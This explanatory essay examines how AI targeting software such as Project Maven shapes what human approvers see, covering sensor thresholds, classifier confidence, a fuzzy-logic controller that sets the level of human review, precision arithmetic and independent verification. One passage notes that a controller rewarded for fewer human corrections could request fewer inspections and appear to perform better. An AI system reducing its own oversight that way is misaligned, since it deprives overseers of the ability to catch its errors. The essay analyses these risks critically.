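Suppose a water tanker leaves a town. A radar detects a moving vehicle, a drone photographs it, and a receiver picks up a military radio somewhere nearby. An hour later, an approver sees the tanker on her map as a single symbol labelled "missile launcher".

Each sensor's own software first separates detections from noise by dropping any signal weaker than a threshold. *Upstream Data Fusion* (Newman and Mitzel, 2013) reports that single-sensor systems have fairly high thresholds, which reduce false alarms and processing load but lose faint signatures. These systems usually also discard data marked as corrupted, even though it could have supported or contradicted another sensor. The software could discard a blurred drone frame of people filling buckets from the tanker at this point. The approver couldn't call it up later, because the fusion software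 would never have received it.

Newman and Mitzel, engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describe data from this early stage as captured "before decisions are made". They mean "decision" in a technical sense, but these decisions still limit what people later in the process can know. Their method collects data before the usual thresholds apply, sets very low ones, and relies on other sensors to filter out the extra false alarms. By their account, a live demonstration in 2006 located targets accurately with very few false alarms, despite countermeasures. The method still discards detections, but it does so later, when other sensors don't confirm them, so it may reject a real object that only one sensor can see.

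The software also has to align the reports in time and place, since every sensor has its own clock, coordinates and errors. At 60 kilometres an hour, the tanker covers about 83 metres in five seconds, so a five-second clock error can put it where another vehicle was. Engineers choose how much error to assume for each sensor. The approver sees a point on a map, and Newman and Mitzel note that users don't normally receive measurements as detailed as the fusion software needs.

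The software then performs association, working out which reports concern the same object. The radio could be in the tanker, in a pickup behind it or in a house by the road. Newman and Mitzel's software keeps several such hypotheses, scores them as evidence arrives, and settles on the likeliest over time. Simpler software may commit to one at once. In either case, a map with one symbol shows only the chosen hypothesis. An approver who saw "radio in tanker 55 per cent, radio in pickup 40 per cent" might well ask for another look, but she has no reason to if she sees only a launcher with a military radio on board.

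Then a classifier, the model that assigns the label, has to pick a type from a list that people gave it. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual last step, called softmax. It turns the network's raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

confidence in a type = exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over every type on the list.

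Suppose the list contains launcher, tank and crane, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The launcher gets a confidence of 0.67. If someone adds "water tanker" to the list, with a score of 3, and the other scores stay the same, the launcher's confidence falls to 0.24, even though the photograph hasn't changed. In practice, adding a type means retraining the model, which would shift the other scores too, and designers can include a category for "none of these". But a confidence figure of this kind always depends on which alternatives somebody included, and the approver may see the figure without seeing the list.

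An hour into the track, a local contact reports that the vehicle is carrying water. How the software treats this report depends on more settings. Llinas and colleagues point out that most common fusion methods treat all sources as equally reliable, which is often wrong. They also describe methods that can reject new information if it would move the estimate too far from what the software expected. Such a filter is useful because sensors do produce false readings, but it could also reject a report that would save the tanker, since such a report is likely to be surprising.

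### Relations, intent and rank

The higher levels depend more on definitions. Steinberg, in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, places tasks such as analysing an enemy's force structure at level 2 and assessing threats at level 3. Llinas and colleagues use the example of a convoy, which a designer can define as a cluster of vehicles or as vehicles in particular roles, including a required lead vehicle. A water tanker stuck behind two army lorries is in a convoy under the first definition, but under the second the software would also have to find a leader. The approver sees the word "convoy" on her screen and probably doesn't know which definition produced it.

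For people, the definition can be a pattern of behaviour. In a counterterrorism example from the same paper, an analyst studies the contacts, payments and activities of one cell and turns the pattern into a template for finding similar cells. The template contains what the cell's members had in common, but it may not contain the innocent reasons why somebody else might make the same calls and payments. Whoever approves a match sees only that the person fits the template.

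*Data Fusion Group Perspective*, a set of slides by White from around 1998, includes estimating intent in level 3. White, who chaired the group behind the model, rated the techniques for levels 2 and 3 "relatively immature" at the time. Language models have since taken over some of this work, so his rating is out of date, but intent is still harder to check than position, because an analyst can use a second drone to see where a vehicle is but not what its driver means to do.

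Ranking targets is the step that depends most directly on people's values. Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit, in *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making*, propose software that calculates how much an attack on each target would contribute to the mission's goals, and what its drawbacks would be. Suppose target A has a military value of 8 and an expected civilian harm of 6, while target B has a value of 6 and a harm of 2. If the software subtracts 0.3 from the military value for each unit of harm, A scores 6.2 and B scores 5.4, so A ranks first. If it subtracts 0.6, A scores 4.4 and B scores 4.8, so B ranks first, even though the facts about both targets are the same.

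Kerbusch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because commanders would have to state their preferences openly and others could trace a ranking back to them. They have a point, since a staff officer who ranks targets by instinct leaves nothing to trace. But the advantage depends on the commander setting the weights and the approver being able to look them up. Otherwise the approver gets only a numbered list, and if she has time for only the first forty entries, the weights have also determined which targets nobody will consider that day.

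### A controller for human oversight

Software could also determine how much checking each target gets. Lowrance and colleagues, at the US Army War College, worry that AI could detect thousands of possible targets in seconds, with too few analysts to review them. They propose an automatic controller that sends each target through one of three routes.

All three routes reserve the last step, final validation and authorisation, for a person. With maximum human involvement, a person also verifies the output of every stage before the target goes to the next. With minimum involvement, AI handles detection, the choice of weapon and the check for risks to civilians and friendly forces, and a person is involved only in the last step. The moderate route is the same, except that a person must also inspect the output if the classifier's confidence or the risk assessment misses a strict threshold.

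The controller determines how much people are involved from two numbers, the AI's confidence in the detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. Each number can be low, moderate or high, and nine rules cover the combinations. Human involvement is at its maximum when both are low and at its minimum when both are high.

The design uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high, so four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The programmer has given every rule a value of 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. The controller averages the four values. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything else means moderate.

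Suppose the commander turns the tolerance dial all the way up while confidence stays at 66. Two rules apply, each with a weight of one half. The rule for high confidence and high tolerance has a value of 0, so the result depends on the value the programmer wrote for moderate confidence and high tolerance, in a table the commander may never have seen. If that value is also 0, the average is 0 and nobody has to check the detection before the final step. If it is 0.5, the average is 0.25, which barely counts as moderate, and a person would probably have to inspect the detection.

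There is a reasonable case for the dial. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun in open country has grounds to accept risks she would refuse in a crowded city, and the dial records her choice. Lowrance and colleagues chose it because commanders would struggle to relate risk to a classifier's threshold. But in this design, the programmer still has to translate the commander's risk setting into a threshold.

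The controller also relies on the classifier's confidence to determine when people need to check an image. The same paper warns that a model trained on summer pictures of exposed vehicles is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden vehicles in winter. Its confidence may not drop when this happens, and if it stays high, the controller will skip human checks on the images that need them. The officer at the last step would also have to know which route a target took, because the same nomination may reach her after several people have verified it or after none has.

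Lowrance and colleagues propose this but report no trial of it. They thank the 18th Airborne Corps for its support, and the corps used Maven in its exercises, but that doesn't mean Maven works this way. They also suggest that a later version could learn when to involve people from rewards and penalties based on whether humans had to correct its past decisions. That would need careful design, because people can correct only what they inspect. A controller that asked for fewer inspections could receive fewer corrections and appear to perform better.

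### Have the designers already decided?

People chose all these settings, including what the screen shows when it opens, so one could argue that the decision has passed to them rather than to a machine.

This is close to the truth for objects that fall below the threshold, because no analyst, lawyer or commander considers them. The person who set the threshold made the only human choice that affected them. The claim is much less convincing for a nominated target. The designer had never heard of this tanker when she made a rule for thousands of images, much as a legislator sets a speed limit without fining any particular driver. The approver could also still refuse the strike.

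Designers also don't choose everything that results from their work. They select the training images, but an automatic search then adjusts the network's parameters to fit them. Nobody chose the combination of pixels that makes a water tanker score highly as a launcher. That part of the outcome comes from a machine, in the sense that no person intended it or could easily have predicted it.

Maven also has more than one designer. According to CSIS, from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced its computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office managed the text functions and paid for the licences. Palantir integrated the software. A headquarters that uses the map may have had little part in this work.

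Commanders have always worked within limits that others set in advance, such as rules of engagement and no-strike lists. But somebody with authority issues those rules, and the officers who must follow them can read them. A contractor could set a threshold of 0.6 in a configuration file to reduce false alarms in a test, and perhaps no officer would realise that it also limits which vehicles the force will consider.

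Settings therefore shift authority to designers mainly when commanders don't know about them or can't change them. A commander who sets the threshold herself, knowing roughly how many false alarms and missed vehicles to expect, still makes that part of the decision herself, but earlier.

### What is missing from the picture

The picture may also be incomplete because the software never received facts that would change the decision, including those that would rule a target out. Llinas and colleagues write that a fusion process "never sees this real-world", only what sensors and sources provide.

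Building 212 in the invented ranked list is a former command post that is now a clinic. The approver might not know about the clinic for several different reasons.

Perhaps nobody collected the relevant fact. The commander's priorities determine where sensors go, and finding clinics may not have been among them. A roof looks much the same from above whoever is underneath it. Sometimes a sensor records the evidence but nobody looks at it, as happened with some of the drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan that CSIS describes. Software can now search such footage, but it will find only the kinds of things it was built to find.

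The fact may also have been collected but never connected to the target. A health ministry's register might list the clinic by street name, while the target record uses a building number. White's slides already listed systems that "can't talk to one another" among the main defects of data fusion. Maven has probably improved this a lot. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such tools people spent about 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. But connecting systems is still a problem for the Pentagon's wider plan to link its forces. In an April 2025 report cited by CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed restrictive data rules among the obstacles.

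The record can also be out of date. "Command post" was correct when an analyst entered it. When a new report says "clinic", a person or the software has to judge whether the building has changed or the report is wrong. Llinas and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem in fusing reports from several sources. Ten old reports can outweigh one new one, even though all ten describe the building as it was last year. The approver can't tell which entries are old unless the screen shows their dates.

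Finally, the system may hold the fact without displaying it. The clinic could be on a map layer that is off by default, or in a note three clicks away. An approver with twenty seconds for each building will see little beyond the default view. Kerbusch and colleagues observe that different levels of command may consider different things relevant and so keep different models of the same world. A brigade might know about the clinic while the headquarters above it has a map that doesn't show it.

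These failures add up quickly. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that someone collects the fact about the clinic. If so, there is a 0.9 chance that the system connects it to building 212, then a 0.9 chance that it survives as the current entry, and then a 0.9 chance that it appears on the approver's screen. The chance that she sees it is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

Even though each of the four stages works nine times out of ten, she would approve or refuse about one strike in three without the fact that should have ruled it out. A perfect display would raise the chance of the fact reaching her only to 73 per cent, because the other three stages would still lose facts. For the fact to reach her 90 per cent of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 97.4 per cent of the time.

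The figures are invented, and a real fact may have several ways of reaching the approver, which would improve the odds. But the odds could also be worse, because armed forces build targeting systems to find launchers and command posts, so facts about clinics may well be more likely to drop out at each stage.

An approver can't recover information that earlier steps left out just by taking more care. She can refuse a strike if she sees a photograph of a water tanker labelled "launcher", because the mismatch is visible. But if building 212 appears as a command post with no mention of its clinic, nothing on the screen reveals the omission, and a second approver looking at the same screen wouldn't see it either. The absence of a blue no-strike box is ambiguous, because it can mean that someone checked for protected sites and found none, or that nobody checked.

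She has even less control over what the system never nominated, because she can only veto its proposals. She can't refuse a strike to protect a family beside the target if no sensor detected them and the estimate of civilian harm therefore omits them. She also can't choose the real launcher two streets away if the classifier missed it.

Lowrance and colleagues accept that confidence scores can't solve the problem of missed targets. Their only remedy is for analysts to spot-check sensor data without AI cues. Those checks take up some of the time the software was supposed to save, and they still would not find the clinic, which may look like any other building in every image. To find it, someone would have to search sources other than the images for reasons not to strike.

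## How accurate must the picture be for approval to mean something?

An approver needs time to look for reasons not to strike, and she needs it most when many of the software's nominations are wrong. How many are wrong depends on the software's accuracy, but "accuracy" can refer to several quantities, and software can score well on one of them even if most of its nominations are mistakes.

### Ten thousand objects

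Suppose sensors cover a district with 10,000 vehicles and buildings, 200 of which are lawful military targets. Software examines all of them. It nominates 90 per cent of the real targets (its sensitivity) and mistakenly nominates 2 per cent of everything else (its false-positive rate).

The software therefore finds 180 of the 200 targets and misses 20. It also nominates 2 per cent of the other 9,800 objects, which makes 196 mistakes. The approver receives 376 nominations, of which 180 are right. The share that are right is the precision:

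precision = 180 ÷ (180 + 196) ≈ 0.48.

Even with an error rate of only 2 per cent, an approver who accepted the whole queue would attack more wrong objects than right ones.

The software sorts 97.8 per cent of the 10,000 objects correctly, which is its accuracy in the everyday sense. A program that never nominated anything would score 98 per cent, because it would be right about all 9,800 objects that aren't targets.

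Press reports sometimes confuse these quantities. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* describes the 10 per cent error reported for Israel's Lavender as a "false positive rate". In this district, a false-positive rate of 10 per cent would produce 980 wrong nominations, while a queue of 376 nominations with 10 per cent wrong would contain about 38 wrong ones.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of objects that are lawful targets. If half of the 10,000 objects were targets, the same software would make 4,500 correct nominations and 100 wrong ones, a precision of 98 per cent. If only ten were targets, it would make nine correct nominations and 200 wrong ones, a precision of 4 per cent.

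Military planners already reason this way. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson relays the argument that a less reliable algorithm would be acceptable in a section of sea that civilian ships had had time to leave, but not in a city. The arithmetic supports this as long as the civilian ships have left. The approver would have to learn that from another source, because the algorithm's test results don't show whether they have.

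The base rate can also change during a campaign. Suppose the force has destroyed most of the targets in the district and only 50 are left among roughly 10,000 objects. The software now makes 45 correct nominations and 199 wrong ones, so its precision has fallen from 48 to 18 per cent although nobody has changed the model. An approver whose trust was based on the earlier precision would now trust the software too much.

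The confidence scores next to the nominations are calibrated if they match the results, so that about 80 per cent of nominations with a score of 0.8 turn out to be right. Calibration alone doesn't make the scores useful. If the software gave all 376 nominations a score of 0.48, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't help anyone tell a launcher from a water tanker.

Calibration is also hard to check in targeting. *Raven Sentry*, an article published by the US Army War College, describes an algorithm that predicted the locations of future attacks in Afghanistan. Analysts can check such a forecast by waiting to see whether an attack happens. An air strike wrecks the object, so the force may never find out whether the label was right unless somebody investigates.

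### Two approvers and three thresholds

A careful approver reviews the 376 nominations. She rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. She approves 171 lawful targets and about 39 other objects, so 81 per cent of the strikes she approves are against lawful targets.

A hurried approver rejects only 10 per cent of the wrong nominations and none of the right ones. He approves all 180 lawful targets and about 176 other objects, so 51 per cent of the strikes are right, compared with 48 per cent without him.

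An approval's likelihood ratio measures how much the approval means. It is the chance that the approver accepts a right nomination divided by the chance that she accepts a wrong one. For the careful approver it is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75, and for the hurried one it is 1 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that an approved nomination is right equal the odds before the review multiplied by this ratio. The queue starts with odds of 180 to 196, or 0.92 to 1. The careful approver's acceptance raises them to about 4.4 to 1, while the hurried one's raises them to just over even. Someone who accepts everything has a ratio of 1, so her approval leaves the odds unchanged.

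The accuracy required therefore depends on who checks the picture and on the standard the force sets. Suppose a force wants 95 per cent of its strikes to hit lawful targets, which means odds of 19 to 1. With the careful approver, the software needs a precision of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, because his review multiplies those odds by 4.75. With the hurried approver, it needs a precision of about 94.5 per cent, so his review adds about half a percentage point.

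Whoever sets the software's threshold can also change the precision. These rates are invented too, but any detector involves a trade-off of this kind.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Right nominations | Wrong nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 140 | 20 | 88% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 190 | 490 | 28% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds ten real targets and 294 mistaken nominations. If the careful approver kept up her rates, she would approve about ten more lawful targets and 59 more wrong objects. But she probably couldn't, because nominations in a six-hour shift would rise from 376 to 680, cutting her time for each from 57 seconds to 32.

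With no review, the high threshold produces 20 wrong strikes, about half as many as the careful approver lets through at the middle threshold. It also misses 60 real targets, some of which may fire on the force's own troops. A commander might reasonably choose either option, but a force that mainly wants to avoid wrong strikes would do better to raise the threshold than to add a hurried approver.

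### What the published figures measure

Outsiders can't calculate Maven's current precision from public figures. The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the news platform Nordot's account of that report, soldiers using various types of imagery correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate was about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow.

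"Correctly identified a tank 60 per cent of the time" could mean that Maven finds 60 of every 100 tanks (its sensitivity) or that 60 of every 100 objects it calls tanks are tanks (its precision). If the figure is a sensitivity, then in the district above, with the same false-positive rate of 2 per cent, Maven would make 120 right nominations and 196 wrong ones, a precision of 38 per cent. The comparison with soldiers is fair only if they and the software looked at the same images, and it doesn't show whether the soldiers or the software would send an approver fewer false alarms. The figures are also old by the standards of computer vision. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figures.

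*Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. "Success rate" is as ambiguous as Bloomberg's wording, but a fall of that size matters on either reading.

The same review reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. Part of the reason may be that the targets are so small. Frank Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) says in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that an object of interest fills about 0.02 per cent of a satellite's field of view. The rest is background that the software can mistake for a target.

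Ten errors per square kilometre is a density, so it doesn't give Maven's precision without the number of correct detections. But it does suggest how much filtering took place. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 potential targets to Ukraine on its record day. At ten errors per square kilometre, Maven would have produced that many wrong detections in 27 square kilometres, and the corps was surely searching a far larger area. Either people or further software must have thrown out most of the detections before the corps passed any to the Ukrainians. If people did much of the filtering, their review had a large effect. However, the two figures may come from different months, so this is only a rough inference.

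Official accounts from 2025 and 2026 contain fewer numbers of this kind. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, a speech from May 2025, Whitworth (2025) called telling combatants from non-combatants the most vital thing in targeting. He then said that the best measure of a year was how quickly NGA ran its models, and reported that their delay had fallen by 80 per cent. He also announced that NGA had accredited two models, but gave no error rates for them. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy".

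The US Army is testing target recognition in a prototype command system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, soldiers spent a week training the models on old vehicles that the army uses for target practice. When the software identifies one as a tank, this generates a fire mission. A good result on those vehicles would be weak evidence that the software can recognise moving tanks in another landscape, whose crews are trying to hide them.

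Independent figures may become harder to get. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, asked Hegseth to justify steep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office and his decision to classify weapons reports that the office used to publish. Even with full access, old results might not apply to the current system. A Department of Defense guide to testing AI systems (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it difficult to generalise from particular tests.

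### A tank is not yet a target

All these figures concern objects or people in images, and identifying an object doesn't establish that a force may lawfully attack it. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which software searched satellite images for targets, soldiers confirmed its choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The target was a decommissioned tank, which was sensible for an exercise. In a war, though, an abandoned tank may have no military value, and a test of object recognition would still count the label as correct.

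The gap is wider for objects that civilians also use. One example comes from *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. The survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that all three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If he is telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the people who received the detection misjudged what it meant.

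The two kinds of error compound. If 90 per cent of the labels are right, and 90 per cent of the correctly labelled objects are lawful targets, the precision is 81 per cent. The second share may well be that high for the label "tank". For "vehicle", it could be close to the share of all vehicles that are lawful targets, so even perfect vehicle detection could produce a queue mostly of civilians' cars.

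### The argument from superior accuracy

Even so, software might do all this better than the people who check it. A member of the Maven team who witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human", he said, in a passage Kraus quotes.

This view creates a dilemma for anyone who defends human approval. If the software is more accurate than the approver, her review adds little, and she should defer to the software because her overrides will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the software is less accurate, her review matters, but she has to reject a large part of the queue every day while her superiors want faster results. A unit may not tolerate this for long. In Somalia, where more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, special operators at first found the software useless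 and disconnected it.

Some of the evidence for Maven is impressive. In a case from *Point, click, destroy*, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. It had taken the analyst 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. The team chose this one video because a person had nearly missed something in it, so it can't show how often software beats analysts. But a Google engineer complained to Manson that people never specify how AI will save lives, and this case is a specific example.

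The shepherd example also shows that the best threshold depends on what a detection is used for, because wrongly reporting a shepherd delays a strike, while wrongly reporting a launcher may cause one. A force could therefore set a low threshold for detecting civilians and a high one for nominating targets, and accept many more false alarms about civilians than about targets.

An approver can improve on software that is more accurate than she is, so the first half of the dilemma, that she should defer to it, doesn't follow. Suppose the careful approver had to sort all 10,000 objects without software, accepting 95 per cent of the lawful targets and 20 per cent of everything else, as she does with the nominations. She would approve 190 lawful targets and 1,960 other objects, a precision of 9 per cent, compared with the software's 48 per cent. But when she checks the software's nominations, precision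 rises to 81 per cent. Her check helps as long as she rejects a larger share of the software's mistakes than of its correct nominations.

This calculation assumes that she can recognise an object the software has wrongly flagged as easily as any other object that isn't a target. But the objects the software wrongly flags may be the ones that look most like launchers, so she may mistake them for launchers too. If she sees the same image and makes the same mistakes, the dilemma holds and her review adds nothing.

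A system that is more accurate than a person may still not be accurate enough. Suppose a force considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as leaving a lawful target alone. It should then attack only when the target is more than 90 per cent likely to be lawful. An approver who knows only that the software nominated an object should refuse all 376 nominations, even if no human could have produced a better list.

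Review can still be worthwhile when the software is excellent. At a precision of 99 per cent, a queue of 376 contains about 372 lawful targets and four mistakes. The careful approver stops three of the mistakes but also wrongly rejects 19 lawful targets. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, her review does more good than harm, because stopping three wrong strikes outweighs missing up to 27 lawful targets. If the two are equally bad, her review does more harm than good. Whether she should defer to the software therefore depends on a judgement about the value of civilian lives, which cannot be settled by testing the software.

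### Average accuracy and the case at hand

An approver has to judge one object, and an accuracy rate averaged over many others may be a poor guide to it. Suppose testers check 1,000 nominations and find that 95 per cent were right. Of the 1,000, 900 came from open desert, where 99 per cent were right, and 100 came from villages, where only 60 per cent were. An approver looking at a truck in a village should start from 60 per cent, but if she knows only the average, she will trust the nomination far too much.

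The drops in performance in snow and in the Philippines suggest that real differences can be this large when models work outside their training conditions. Operators can't always see that performance has dropped, so *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing systems under different operational conditions and telling users where the results were poor.

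War makes this harder than most other uses of AI. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, notes in its summary of the same research that combat data is scarce and that deception can skew it. An enemy who learns what the software looks for can also change the mix of objects it has to classify. If he puts 300 dummy launchers in the district and the software nominates 270 of them, its precision falls from 48 to 28 per cent.

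In the software's defence, snow and decoys also fool people, and the soldiers' 84 per cent is an average too. An approver who rejects a nomination only because averages can mislead has no better reason than one who accepts it because the average is high. She needs to know something about the particular case, for instance that it comes from a village and that the software does badly in villages. Even that knowledge can go out of date. Manson told the podcast that the team supporting Ukraine had its algorithms retrained overnight, so an approver's experience of the software on Monday might not apply on Tuesday.

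### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As software improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, partly because the obvious ones tend to be fixed first. Early versions of Maven labelled clouds as flying school buses, which any analyst would reject at a glance. A model that no longer makes such mistakes may still confuse a launcher with a water tanker under a tarpaulin, and the analyst may make the same mistake.

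Approvers also get less practice at spotting wrong nominations as the system becomes more precise. At a precision of 48 per cent, about half of the nominations are wrong. At 99 per cent, an approver who spends a minute on each nomination sees a wrong one about every hour and forty minutes. If nobody tells her when she has missed one, she doesn't learn what to look for.

Even a perfectly rational approver would miss a larger share of wrong nominations when the software is more precise. Suppose she notices a hose on the side of a supposed launcher, a detail ten times as likely on a wrong nomination as on a right one. If the software's precision is 48 per cent, the hose lowers the chance that the target is lawful to about 8 per cent, and she should refuse. If the precision is 99 per cent, the hose lowers that chance only to about 91 per cent, and by the nine-to-one standard she should still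 approve the strike. If this is the one nomination in a hundred that is wrong, the force bombs a water tanker even though she noticed the hose and reasoned correctly.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first. He came around, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each item. He had good reason to trust the nominations if nearly all of them were right, but was negligent if half were wrong. Neither he nor his commander could tell which it was without knowing the system's precision, because his clicks would look the same in either case.

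Higher precision doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, because faster software can produce more nominations. GZERO Media reports that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Suppose precision rose at the same time from 90 to 97 per cent. The number of wrong nominations would still increase from 100 a day to 150, and an approver would have to find them among 4,850 correct ones.

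## When is a check on the picture independent?

A commander worried about wrong nominations in a queue can ask a second person to review it, but how much this helps depends on what that person looks at. If a colleague opens the same record for building 212, she will find no more sign of the clinic that has moved in than the first approver did, and both officers will have signed on the basis of that record alone.

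The second look can still help, because the colleague may notice that the first officer misread the address or clicked on the wrong building. To catch a mistake in the picture itself, she needs independent verification, a check whose evidence and reasoning would not fail for the same cause as the thing she is checking.

Two sensors are independent if, when one is wrong about an object, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it. The definition refers to errors because two good sensors will agree about most objects just by being right.

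### Source, processing, reviewer and incentive

A check can repeat an error in the picture because both rely on the same source. For example, an ally's target list adds no evidence about building 212 if the ally copied the entry from the force's own database.

Separate sources can also go through the same processing. In the earlier example of the water tanker, the reports came from a radar and a radio receiver, but the fusion software wrongly attached the radio signal to the tanker. An approver who looks up both reports will find that they support each other, because the software has already joined them. To check whether they belong together, somebody has to look at the reports from before they were joined, or run those through software that works differently.

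A check may also lack independence because the reviewer already knows an earlier verdict. An analyst who identified a vehicle as a launcher an hour ago may see a launcher again in new footage, and so may a colleague who hears his verdict before she looks.

Incentives also affect independence. If a commander rates officers by how many targets they approve in a shift, they all have a reason to accept doubtful nominations. They will tend to err in the same direction even if they use different evidence and never speak to each other.

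| Check on building 212 | New source? | New processing? | New reviewer? | Different incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague in the cell opens the same record | No | No | Yes | No |
| A second vision model analyses the same image | No | Yes | No | No |
| The same analyst watches new drone video | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An officer outside the cell asks an aid agency that works nearby | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

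The aid agency is the most likely to know about the clinic. New video might show patients arriving, if the analyst is open to seeing them. The second vision model may be excellent, but its input would still be images of the roof.

### Counting one report three times

Bayes' rule shows how much damage a hidden copy can do. Suppose one in ten of the heavy vehicles on a road is a launcher, so the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 9. A source reports that it is one, and such a report is nine times as likely when it is true as when it is false. The report therefore multiplies the odds by 9:

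- after one report, the odds are 9 to 9, a probability of 50 per cent;
- after two independent reports, they are 81 to 9, or 90 per cent;
- after three, they are 729 to 9, or 98.8 per cent.

If the second and third reports only repeat the first, they would have arrived whatever the vehicle was, so each multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability is still 50 per cent. A force that wants 95 per cent of its strikes to hit lawful targets would attack if the reports were independent and hold back if they were repeats, but the approver may see three matching reports on her screen in both cases.

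Even a suspicion of copying should lower her confidence a good deal. Suppose an independent source reports "launcher" for 90 per cent of launchers and 10 per cent of other vehicles, and there is an even chance that the second source copied the first. After a first report of "launcher", the second will agree with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the vehicle is a launcher, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it isn't. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.7. If she put the probability of a launcher at 50 per cent after the first report, the second raises it to 63 per cent, compared with 90 if copying were ruled out. If the chance of copying is one in ten, the second report raises it to 83 per cent.

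Engineers who build sensor networks know this problem well. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call it "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*. According to a textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), data streams can become correlated because they reuse the same map or prior assumption, or because one stream already contains measurements from the other. All of these could happen in a headquarters that merges 179 feeds.

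### Covariance intersection

Double counting also makes locations look more certain than they are. Suppose two estimates of a launcher's position each have a variance of 100 square metres. Variance is the average squared error, so the typical error is about 10 metres. The usual way to fuse independent estimates is to add the inverses of their variances:

1 ÷ fused variance = 1/100 + 1/100, so the fused variance is 50.

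When the software averages the two positions, the typical error appears to fall to 7 metres. That is correct if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. But the variance of the average, in square metres, is 50 × (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 75, and with a correlation of 1, when both estimates contain the same error, it is still 100.

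*State Estimation* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which software fuses an estimate with itself and halves the stated variance without any new evidence. Repeated exchanges make this worse. Suppose two headquarters start with the same radar's estimate, with a variance of 100 square metres, and take turns sending each other their latest estimate. If each fuses what it receives as though it were new, the stated variance falls to 50, then 33, then 20, then 12.5. After four messages, one headquarters believes it knows the position to within about 3.5 metres, although the only evidence is still one radar reading accurate to about 10 metres.

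Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a safer rule, covariance intersection, in 1997. For estimates with variances A and B, the fused variance P comes from

1/P = w/A + (1 − w)/B,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The ordinary formula gives each estimate a full weight of 1, so it counts two estimates' worth of information. Here the weights add up to 1, which leaves no room for counting shared information twice. With two variances of 100, every choice of w gives P = 100. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, works through the same case with variances of 1 and points out that the rule refuses to claim a gain that nobody has shown to exist.

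The rule can still reduce uncertainty when a second estimate is strong where the first is weak. Suppose one radar locates a truck with a variance of 25 from north to south and 400 from east to west, and another radar has these variances reversed. With w at 0.5, the fused variance in each direction is 1 ÷ (0.5/25 + 0.5/400), or about 47. The ordinary formula would give about 24. As long as the radars' own variances don't understate their errors, the figure of 47 won't understate the fused error, however the two radars' errors are correlated.

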